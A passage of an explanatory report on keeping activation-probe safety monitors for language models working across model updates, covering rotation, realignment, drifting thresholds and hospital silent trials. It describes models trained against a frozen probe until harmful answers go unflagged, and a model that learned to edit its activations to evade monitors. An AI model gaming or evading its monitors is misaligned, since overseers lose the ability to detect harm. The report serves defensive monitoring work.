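The picture also explains why a probe can survive a considerable change in the model. A turn of 35 degrees would leave 82% of the horizontal distance, and the AUROC would fall only from 0.998 to 0.990. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports turns of this size. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 samples from a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest. The probes held up about as well on prompts from other sources, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so some of what survived was probably sensitivity to alarming language.

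This is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of over 40% after much lighter fine-tuning. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* makes the discrepancy harder to explain, because none of its 18 main comparisons met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. In its nine LoRA runs, the median AUROC fell by about 0.009, a quarter of the fall in the earlier study, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

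The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. Tsatsos and *Operating-Point Failure* chose a layer where the probe worked well, as a team building a monitor would. Duan counted all six layers equally, and so did Bakker and Louizos for their ordinary probes. The 43% to 54% is therefore better read as evidence that fine-tuning can break a probe than as the odds that it will break a particular monitor.

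A team can check whether its own probe has degraded by replaying a few hundred prompts, without running the probe in shadow mode. With 150 harmful and 150 harmless prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.95 is about 0.014, so a drop of 0.05 will usually be detectable.

### Repairing a probe without labels

Retraining a probe needs labelled examples, which take staff time. Duan tested a repair that needs none. It uses pairs of activations, where both members of a pair come from the same prompt but from different versions of the model:

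1. Run a set of ordinary prompts through the old model and save the activations at the probe's layer.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model and save those activations too.
3. Find the matrix A that, multiplied by each new activation, comes as close as possible to the old activation of the same prompt.
4. From then on, multiply every new activation by A before the frozen probe reads it.

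In the graph-paper example, the pairs would show that (1, 1.73) used to be (2, 0), and A would turn the whole sheet back by 60 degrees. The prompts don't need to be labeled as harmful or harmless, because the fit only compares each prompt with itself before and after the model changes.

The repair need not make the probe slower. If w is the probe's list of weights and x an activation from the new model, then

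w · (A x) = (Aᵀ w) · x

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The team can compute Aᵀw once and use it as the new list of weights.

Duan tried realignment on 216 cells. It repaired all 111 that needed repair, and the other 105 needed none. The criterion was generous, since a probe had to recover only half of its lost AUROC, but most recovered more. The personal-data probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. As a control, Duan shuffled the pairs so that each new activation was matched with the wrong prompt, and this made the probes worse. Realignment restores the ranking of prompts, but *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* shows that it often leaves the false-alarm rate at the old threshold off target.

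For this repair, a team has to save the old model's activations before the update, because nobody can run new prompts through that model once the lab has retired it. Activations for 1,000 prompts, from a layer with 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, take up only about 8 megabytes. A monitor in shadow mode already receives activations from real traffic and could save a sample of them with the prompts, if privacy rules allow it. If the monitor is switched off, its owners would have to remember to save the activations at every release, which seems unlikely for a project that nobody is using.

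### Which monitors to check first

A lab with hundreds of probes may not have time to retest all of them after every update. Duan therefore trained a model to predict how much AUROC each probe would lose, using only facts available before the test. These included the type of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the harmful and harmless groups. Staff would then retest the probes with the largest predicted losses first.

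The predictor's baselines were simple tables of average losses, such as the average for a given update and layer. On a type of update the predictor had never seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the real losses, against 0.58 for the best table. With rechecks limited to 30% of the cells, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler ways of choosing which cells to recheck.

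On a model it had not seen, the predictor was hardly better than a table (0.67 against 0.64). Duan had only two models, so the predictor could learn from just one before being tested on the other. A lab that wanted to use such a predictor would first need records of how well its own probes worked after earlier updates. A small team with three or four monitors should skip the prediction and retest them all.

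### Probes that compare prompts with shared examples

Realignment repairs a probe after the model has changed. Bakker and Louizos tried to build probes that wouldn't need realignment. An ordinary probe can't simply be moved to another model. When the researchers moved such probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same depth and width, the probes performed at chance level on trivia questions.

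Their alternative describes each prompt by its relation to a fixed set of 300 to 600 example prompts, called anchors. The method joins the activations from all of the model's layers into one long list and measures the angle between the new prompt's list u and each anchor's list v:

angle = arccos( (u · v) / (|u| |v|) )

With 300 anchors, each prompt becomes a list of 300 angles, however large the model is. A probe trained on these lists can be applied to a different model once that model has processed the same anchors, which requires no labels. On the graph paper, turning the sheet changes every point's position but not the angles between points.

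On safety tasks, probes performed noticeably worse after being moved to another model. On prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, AUROC fell from 0.949 on the original model to 0.864 after the move. On real conversations from another dataset, Toxic-chat, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. Results varied more for model families outside the original pool, with AUROC on Toxic-chat ranging from 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B to 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. Detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate fell further than AUROC did.

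The method worked better when the same model was updated. In the XSTest experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.081, while anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 and anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042.

The graph-paper explanation doesn't fully account for these results, which the researchers got using the anchors' old activations. If angles helped because everything turns together, the probes should have done best with fresh activations from the updated model, but those were sometimes worse. Combining layers seems to matter more. The anchored probes in this experiment combined six layers, and on the 7B model, versions that read a single layer usually lost more than ordinary probes.

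Anchored probes also need more computing power. For a Llama model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations each, comparing one token with 600 anchors takes about 79 million multiplications, whereas a probe on a single layer needs 4,096. This is still about 2% of the arithmetic that a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs. For a small team, the bigger obstacle is probably getting access to the activations of many layers in a production system.

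### When a probe's scores shape the model

The updates discussed so far did not involve the probe. If a lab trains the model to get better scores from the probe, the probe can fail much more thoroughly, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows. The researchers used two open models that answer harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that they had modified to stop it refusing. At each training step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored them for harmfulness, and the training adjusted the model to lower the scores.

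With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero, meaning the probe rated the answers as safe, but they were still harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations of harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until both lay on the safe side of the probe's boundary. On the graph paper, this is like moving every point 4 units to the left. The harmful group now lies around (−2, 0), where the harmless group used to be, and a probe that flags everything to the right of zero catches 2% of it instead of 98%. The AUROC is still 0.998 because the order of the points hasn't changed.

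When the researchers instead kept refitting the probe to the changing model, the answers became much less harmful. The probe's direction turned by up to 90 degrees over the course of training. The models seldom refused outright. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken.

A shadow log is a ready-made list of conversations with harmfulness scores, so colleagues who train the next model may want to use it, and they could have good reason to. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* used a probe to find the training examples that had taught a model to comply with certain harmful requests, and removing those examples before retraining cut the behaviour by 63%. Filtering data puts less pressure on a probe than training directly against its score, and it may well do no damage. But once the scores have influenced the model, a log with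 few flags is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the model may have learned to avoid being flagged instead of avoiding harm.

A team can guard against this by keeping the log away from the people who train the model, or by recording each time they use it. If the trainers do use the log, the team should fit a new probe to the new model and check whether it agrees with the old one. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, newly fitted probes still worked after the models were trained against a frozen linear probe. Their AUROCs were 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, about the same as before training.

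### Drift and loss of signal

In all these cases the probe no longer matched the model, but the information it needed was still there. If the information itself disappears, neither realigning nor retraining the probe can help. A team can tell which has happened by training a new probe on labelled prompts from the updated model. When Bakker and Louizos moved a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem to GPT-OSS-20B, its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.79, so the information was present but the old probe did not detect it.

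Some evidence suggests that a monitor's signal can be lost. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites an experiment in which a fine-tuned model learned to edit its own activations along the direction a monitor was reading, and could still evade monitors refitted on its ordinary activations. This took deliberate training, and nothing comparable appeared in the routine updates Duan studied.

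The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning could therefore lose their signal without anyone intending it, and refitting them can't recover text that the model never wrote. A team that relies on such a monitor has reason to keep an activation probe running beside it, even if the probe needs frequent repair.

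### From small open models to a lab's own releases

Duan's percentages are not a reliable guide to what a frontier lab would see. The models had 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were stand-ins for what a lab monitors, with short prompts and, in one case, artificial text. Each update also started from the same original model, whereas an unused monitor may have to keep working through several releases in a row, each of which may change the model much more than an adapter does.

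*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* summarises an anonymous study that comes closer to a real sequence of updates. The study followed frozen probes through the successive training stages of two open models, OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the loss in probe performance came from the first stage, in which the model learns from example answers, and less came from the later stages of preference training and reinforcement learning. If the same is true at a large lab, a probe trained on a finished chat model might keep working fairly well through minor releases but fail when the lab starts again from a new base model.

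A lab could test this on its own models in a few days, using two past releases, a few hundred labelled prompts and a probe trained on the older release. A small team would learn more about its own monitor from this test than from any of the published rates.

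## Alarm thresholds left unchanged across model releases

A probe can pass such a test with an unchanged AUROC and still be unusable, because its threshold no longer suits the scores it produces on the new model.

In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned that even improving one system's output can harm another system that uses it as input. In their example, a model had learned to allow for an input that was always slightly wrong, so correcting the input without notice would upset the model's results. An alarm threshold that suits one model's scores is vulnerable in the same way when a new release changes those scores.

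### What happens when every score moves

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of those prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. If harmful prompts score 3 standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread, the probe catches 75% of them.

If a model update then raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new harmless average, and 9.2% of harmless prompts reach it. The AUROC stays the same.

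| Scores after the update | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All one standard deviation higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All one standard deviation lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

Reviewers will notice the upward shift because it produces far too many false alarms. The downward shift is easier to overlook, because a monitor that rarely raises an alarm can appear to be working well.

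The same upward shift increases false positives by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. It would raise a false-positive rate of 5% to 26%, about a fivefold increase. It would raise a rate of 0.05%, like the one in Anthropic's shadow run, to 1.1%, a 22-fold increase. At a million exchanges a day, that would take the log from about 500 flags a day to 11,000.

### Eighteen tests on public models

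Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim of Kookmin University in Seoul, who wrote *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how far real updates move a monitor's operating point, the pair of error rates it has at its chosen threshold. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models, two of them on a second set of prompts as well, which gave 18 main test cells.

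For each cell, they trained linear probes on the older model, using a pool of 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and chose the layer where the probes ranked unseen prompts best. They set the threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. Then they switched to the newer model, kept the same probe and threshold, and measured error rates on prompts they had not yet used. They repeated the random split between threshold-setting and test prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results, so a lucky split can't explain the findings.

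The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cells and at least halved in one. No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows six of these cells. Its ratios are averages over the 1,000 splits, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the average rates.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
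| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.1 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The top row is the Mistral update already mentioned, in which the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a million harmless prompts, that is about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The detection rate doubled, and detection rates rose in all ten cells where false alarms at least doubled. A team that checked this monitor only with planted harmful prompts would have concluded that the update had improved it.

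The bottom row closely matches the downward shift in the worked example. The share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from about three-quarters to just over a third, while its AUROC barely moved. That release also changed two settings that govern how the model handles word positions and long text, and Shire and Kim did not separate the effect of those changes from that of the new weights. This is the only cell of its kind, so it shows that an update can disable a monitor unnoticed but is little evidence of how often this happens.

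Even a minor model update can make an unchanged alarm threshold unreliable. The activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are very similar, scoring at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a standard scale where 1 means identical, but false positives still tripled.

An acceptable overall false-positive rate can also hide a problem with one kind of prompt. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate rose by only 17%, but the monitor flagged XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding prompts 2.2 times as often. Security professionals and nurses write prompts like these, and they are probably the most likely to complain.

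The researchers repeated the tests with a looser threshold, set to flag 5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%. Five cells doubled instead of ten, and the same one halved. The five that no longer doubled still changed by factors of 1.6 to 1.8, down from 2.1 to 3.2 at the 1% threshold.

Some kinds of training seem to move scores much more than others. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate was at most 1.6 times its target at any layer with general training, but 21 times its target at the worst layer with safety training. Longer training did no further damage in either case. They think safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the boundary that the probe treats as harmful. They did only one training run of each kind and length, but if they are right, the updates that make a model safer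 could be the most likely to disrupt its monitors.

### Why the two phases cannot be compared

Shire and Kim's study had two phases of nine cells each. False positives at least doubled in eight cells in the first phase. In the second, they doubled in two cells and halved in one. Most updates in the first phase turned a base model into one that follows instructions, while most in the second were later releases or training steps of models that already followed instructions. A team could easily conclude from this that only the step from a base model is dangerous.

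The design doesn't support that conclusion, because the phases differ in other ways too. Probes read the bare prompt in the first phase, but in the second they nearly always read it inside the model's own chat template. The first phase mostly used Aegis 2.0, a public set of safety prompts, and the second used only another set, WildGuardMix. The researchers had no written rule for picking the updates in the first phase, but they fixed one for the second before they had any of its test scores.

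The same model release can cause too many alarms in one monitor and too few in another, depending on which tokens the probe reads. In the second phase, probes averaged the activations over the user's words. When Shire and Kim repeated that phase with probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt, as Duan's did, false positives doubled in none of the nine cells and halved in three. For the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio was 2.25 with the averaging probe and just under 0.5 with the last-token probe, although both read the same layer.

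An anonymous study cited by Shire and Kim gives some independent support for the idea that later updates are milder. It kept a 5% threshold fixed on two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Updates to versions that were already instruction-trained moved the false-positive rate less than updates to the base model did. This is encouraging for a team whose lab ships frequent minor releases, but the Mistral-7B-Instruct case is a good reason to check each one anyway.

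### A check that uses only the mean and spread

A team can check for this failure with harmless prompts alone. It stores the prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the new scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, these two numbers are enough to estimate how many harmless prompts now reach the threshold:

estimated change = Q( (T − m₁) / s₁ ) / Q( (T − m₀) / s₀ )

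T is the threshold, m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and m₁ and s₁ are those after it. Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than z standard deviations above its centre. The check raises an alarm if the estimate is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the old scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the threshold at 2.33. After the update, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and about 6.4% of harmless prompts reach it, up from about 1%. The estimated change is a factor of about 6.4, so the check raises an alarm. If the standard deviation had stayed at 1, 3.4% of harmless prompts would have reached the threshold.

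The spread matters in practice too. Shire and Kim predicted in advance that the mean and the spread together would explain most of the change in false positives in the second phase. The two numbers explained the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cells, which covered several layers for each update. The mean alone did so in 73%.

The researchers tested the mean-and-spread check on 156 cells from the first phase, again covering many layers of each model. It caught 91.8% of the damaged cells and correctly cleared 89.8% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 1.9% of the damaged cells, or two of about 103. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught slightly more damaged cells than the mean-and-spread check, but also raised an alarm for nearly half of the undamaged ones.

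Counting how many stored prompts now reach the threshold is simpler and worked about equally well, catching 93.6% of the damaged cells and clearing 88.6% of the others. But at a 1% threshold, only about two of 200 prompts exceed it, and a count that small is mostly chance. With 200 prompts, the mean-and-spread check distinguished damaged from undamaged cells better because it uses every score. A team with several thousand stored prompts can use the count instead.

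The bell-curve assumption sometimes fails. When the researchers artificially raised or lowered every score, the check still caught 95% of the damage but cleared only 57% of the undamaged cases. Most of the false alarms came from lowered scores. A false alarm does little harm, though, because the team can follow it up with a count on a larger set.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the team can use the same prompts to choose a new threshold. It sorts the prompts' new scores and picks the score that 1% of them reach, which is roughly the tenth-highest for 1,000 prompts. This requires no labeling and no change to the probe. The team needs the prompts themselves because their scores from the old model can't be used to set a threshold for the new one. It should also protect the stored prompts from tampering, since anyone who can add to them can move the threshold.

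In all nine cells of the first phase, re-setting the threshold brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Those averages are over 1,000 random splits, but a team re-sets its threshold only once per release. With 1,000 prompts, re-setting it once will typically give a false-positive rate between 0.7% and 1.3%.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless samples a team needs. For a target rate p and a relative margin of error r, the number is about

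n = 4 / (r² p)

Checking a target false-alarm rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 samples, and checking it to within a tenth takes 40,000. For a target of 0.05%, even the wider margin takes 128,000. Few teams will have that many stored prompts known to be harmless, so a monitor with a very strict threshold probably needs samples of real traffic.

Berlin, who works on security products at Cisco, recalibrates the whole score scale at every release instead of adjusting a single threshold. The method converts raw scores so that 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. A rule such as "block at 0.5" then keeps its meaning when the detector changes. In a test on credit-card transactions, the actual false-positive rates were within about 2% of their targets, for targets down to 0.1%. This could suit a monitor in shadow mode, because colleagues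 who read its log months later wouldn't need to know which model produced each score.

A team that can't tolerate overshooting its target can use a stricter method. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out how many independent harmless samples m a team needs to be confident that the true rate is no higher than a limit α:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Here δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. A 1% limit and a 5% risk require 299 harmless prompts, with the threshold set at the highest score among them. If more than 1% of all harmless prompts scored above that threshold, the chance that none of the 299 did would be below 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. But a threshold chosen this way flags only about 0.3% of harmless prompts on average, so it will miss harmful prompts that a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would have caught.

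These calculations assume that the stored prompts resemble the traffic the monitor will see. Gao tested probes on AI agents that read tool results containing hidden malicious instructions. The model never changed, but thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Gao also points out that a monitor can raise a false alarm at every step of an agent's task. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, it will interrupt 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. A team that reviews whole tasks should therefore set its threshold using the false alarm rate per task.

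### Why the old detection rate may not come back

Re-setting the threshold holds the false-positive rate at a chosen level, but the detection rate at that level depends on the updated model. In the Mistral update with 15.12% false positives, the unchanged monitor caught 79.1% of harmful prompts. After the re-set it caught 35.1%, compared with 39.6% before the update. On WildGuardMix, the detection rate after the same update and re-set was 62.6%, down from 71.3%. In the other seven cells of the first phase, the detection rate stayed close to its old level or rose.

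The detection rate can fall even when the AUROC is steady, because detection at a 1% false-positive rate depends only on how many harmful prompts score above the threshold that 1% of harmless prompts exceed. If an update gives a few odd harmless prompts very high scores, the threshold has to rise above most of them, and many harmful prompts end up below it. Resetting the threshold would not recover the detection losses that Duan measured at 1% false positives, because those measurements already use a threshold adjusted to the updated scores.

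A team therefore needs some labelled harmful prompts as well, to measure detection after each re-set.

A team could set the new threshold without storing prompts by having the shadow monitor flag the same share of live traffic as before, but a monitor that adjusts itself this way would become less sensitive during an attack. The method relies on nearly all traffic being harmless. When Shire and Kim tested it on traffic in which 1% of prompts were harmful, the false-positive rate was between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the monitor caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts, because they took up most of the allowed flags and pushed the threshold up.

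### Realigned probes still need a new threshold

Duan's label-free repair, which maps the new model's activations back onto the old ones, restored the ranking in every stale cell that needed it. Shire and Kim tested whether it also restores the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They fitted two kinds of map in three groups of nine tests, one group for each of the two phases and one for their own fine-tuned models. AUROC had hardly fallen in these tests, so the ranking did not need restoring, and AUROC stayed high after realignment.

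The false-positive rate did not return to its target. It was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests when the map could stretch as well as rotate the activations, and in 13 of the 27 when the map could only rotate them.

The map minimises the average distance between old and new activations, but a threshold depends on a few extreme scores. Suppose the map gets the average score exactly right but leaves the spread 20% too narrow. A threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate then lies 2.91 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33, and the actual rate is 0.18%. Shire and Kim tested an explanation based on shrunken scores and got mixed results, so other errors in the map may matter too.

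A team that realigns a probe should therefore reset the threshold afterwards, because a threshold set beforehand would fit scores that the realigned probe no longer produces.

### Two definitions of a working monitor

Duan uses a different standard from Shire and Kim for whether a monitor survives an update. All 18 of Shire and Kim's main cells met Duan's AUROC criteria, but 11 failed Shire and Kim's own standard. Tsatsos also judged transferred probes by AUROC, and used a default threshold that was not set to achieve a particular false-positive rate.

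The false-positive rate also can't reveal an update that lowers the harmful scores but leaves the harmless ones unchanged. Suppose such an update lowers the harmful scores in the earlier bell-curve example by 1.5 standard deviations. The AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.856 and the detection rate from 75% to 20%, but the false-positive rate stays at exactly 1%. Neither the mean-and-spread check nor re-setting the threshold would reveal the problem.

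The right definition depends on when the lab will use the monitor. If someone may switch it to enforcement at short notice, the existing threshold has to be right on that day, so Shire and Kim's definition applies. The threshold matters less for a shelved monitor because the team can reset it in an afternoon, whereas a probe that no longer ranks examples correctly takes longer to repair. Duan's definition therefore suits a shelved monitor better, although AUROC is a poor way to express it.

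A better single measure for a shelved monitor is its detection rate after its threshold is reset to the false-positive rate the product team would accept. This rate falls when the ranking among the highest scores gets worse, but not just because all the scores have shifted together. AUROC can't replace this measure. In Gao's results, one of the agent probes had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 tasks in which an attack succeeded.

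### When the live flag rate jumps

Suppose a monitor in shadow mode flags 1% of traffic before a model release and 4% in the week after it. The team can't tell from the log whether the model or its users caused the change. The flag rate combines two groups:

flag rate = (share harmful × detection rate) + (share harmless × false-positive rate)

A change in any of these quantities can alter the total. The mix of users is also most likely to change at a release, because a model that is better at coding or security attracts people who want help with those tasks.

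A change in what users ask for can shift a monitor's scores even when the model stays the same. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off in a model. The detector measures how often a large model accepts the words that a small helper model proposes, and treats low acceptance as suspicious. With the same models, the average acceptance rate for harmless prompts was about 0.83 on maths problems and 0.68 on news summaries. The detector could still separate triggered from harmless prompts within each kind of task, with AUROCs of 0.874 to 1.000, but a threshold set on maths problems would have flagged far too many requests for summaries.

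Replay separates the two causes because the stored prompts stay the same. If the updated model makes the monitor flag 4% of the stored harmless prompts, up from 1%, the model is responsible and the team should re-set the threshold. If the figure is still 1%, the traffic has probably changed, and the team should wait to re-set the threshold until staff have graded a sample of the new flags, which may be real attacks. If it is 2%, the model and the traffic have probably each roughly doubled the rate.

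The replay works only if it follows the same path as live traffic. In three of the updates in Shire and Kim's second phase, the text around the user's message changed along with the model. A replay of bare prompts would miss the effect of such a change, and the team would wrongly attribute it to its users. For monitors that read replies, the updated model must also write new replies to the stored prompts, since the old replies come from a model no longer in use.

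A broken data feed can also change the live rate while the replay stays steady. The team can check for this by rescoring a few prompts from the live log offline. If the new scores differ from the live ones, the fault is in the feed.

While the old model is still available, the team can go further and run a sample of the new traffic through both models. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

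| | Stored harmless prompts | Sample of new traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% flagged | 3.5% flagged |
| New model | 1.1% flagged | 4% flagged |

Here most of the increase already appears with the old model, so the users caused it. This comparison is useful when the stored prompts no longer resemble what people ask.

A fall in the live rate deserves as much attention as a jump. After an update like the one to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a monitor that had flagged about 10,000 in a million harmless prompts would flag around 550. It would also miss nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts, though its owner might welcome the shorter log. A shadow log can reveal this loss because scores for harmless prompts fall too. If only the scores for harmful prompts fall, the total number of flags hardly changes, and the team has to replay labelled harmful prompts to detect the loss.

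A team can thus find most threshold failures by replay before the release goes out, without any live traffic. Shadow mode also warns the team when users change between releases, and supplies recent prompts to keep the stored set up to date. In either case, the team should record the false-positive rate that the threshold was meant to achieve and keep the prompts used to set it, so that a successor can check whether the threshold is still right.

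## Silent trials of diagnostic AI in hospitals

Replaying stored prompts works only if they reach the monitor in the same form as live traffic. A diagnostic model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto did well on stored ultrasound images but failed completely on current patients, largely because the new images were in a different file format. The hospital's researchers discovered this in a silent trial, the medical equivalent of shadow mode, in which a model assesses current patients but the clinicians treating them can't see its output.

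### A model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and its failure. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve on their own and others need surgery. To find out which cases need surgery, doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters. A model that could tell this from an early scan might spare many children those tests.

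The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, which was true of 187 scans. They tested the model on a random fifth of the scans and chose a threshold meant to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because a missed obstruction would do more harm than a false alarm.

The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated their patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and later looked up which children had surgery. The first set of results covered 523 scans from 150 children.

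| Test | AUROC | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scans | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| Same scans, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Same scans, saved as JPEG | 0.84 | 99% | 74% |
| Same scans, saved as JPEG, with age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent trial, retrained model with all changes | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

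The original model flagged every scan in the silent trial, so its detection rate rose from 92% to 100%, but its AUROC was no better than chance.

The researchers suspected three causes: patient age, the side of the affected kidney and the image file format. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The stored images were JPEGs, whereas the new ones were PNGs. Applying the same cropping and other processing to the new images made little difference, but then saving them as JPEGs and reading them back in raised the AUROC to 0.84. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and the model had presumably come to depend on the traces this leaves.

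Replaying the stored scans would not have exposed the fault, because those scans were already JPEGs. Anyone reading the log of a silent run would have noticed it within days, before any child had surgery, because the model was obviously wrong to flag every patient. The researchers needed the surgical outcomes to find out whether the repaired model's flags were accurate.

The AUROC of 0.85 after the repair is probably too high, because the researchers used the same scans to choose the repair. The second silent trial is a fairer test. The researchers retrained the model on the original scans and those from the first trial, then ran it on 711 further scans from 202 children. The AUROC was slightly above its original level, but the false-positive rate was 46% rather than the original 31%. As with the probes in the previous section, the ranking had recovered but the error rates at the threshold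 had not. Across 75 obstructed scans and 636 others, the model would have raised about 73 correct flags and 293 false ones. The 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 children, and the analysis treated repeat scans of the same child as independent, so the figures are less certain than they look.

Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the model worked equally well for different groups of patients. It caught at least 95% of obstructed kidneys whatever the child's sex, the side of the swelling or the make of the ultrasound machine. The paper states that the model correctly cleared more than 50% of healthy kidneys in every group, but the figure in its own data is 48% for swelling on the left. Each prediction took less than a minute. Of 44 families who answered a questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care.

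### What hospitals measure in silence

Few silent trials seem to be this thorough, and no formal guidelines exist for them. The most recent review of silent trials, led by Lana Tikhomirov and published in *Nature Health*, found huge variation in how hospitals run them and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used accuracy measures with little clinical value. Others reported the bare minimum and did not describe how the model performed in a clinical setting.

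A broader review suggests that published evidence is scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of medical AI after the development stage. They found 1,214 records, of which 18 qualified, and they name four that used silent trials, shadow mode or another form of staged introduction. In one of these, researchers ran a model for managing blood cultures without showing clinicians its output. They tracked accuracy, contaminated samples, admissions and the mix of patients. The model's performance stayed stable although conditions in the hospital changed.

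In two others of the 18 studies, overall accuracy was a poor warning signal. In one, the patient data had drifted in clinically meaningful ways without an obvious fall in accuracy. In the other, the predicted risks became less reliable, though the model still ranked patients about as well as before.

A silent run can't show whether the output changes what clinicians do or helps patients. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that this requires a study in which clinicians see the output.

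### Diagnoses that arrive later

Researchers can count the cases a model missed more easily in hospitals than in AI labs. Patients usually come back, and their records may later show what was wrong, whether or not the model flagged them.

*Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports a silent trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. For 296 days, the model estimated each arriving patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days of discharge. It made 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients and triggered no alerts. The researchers then searched the records for diagnosis codes for suicide attempts and checked those cases by hand. They found 129 attempts by 85 people.

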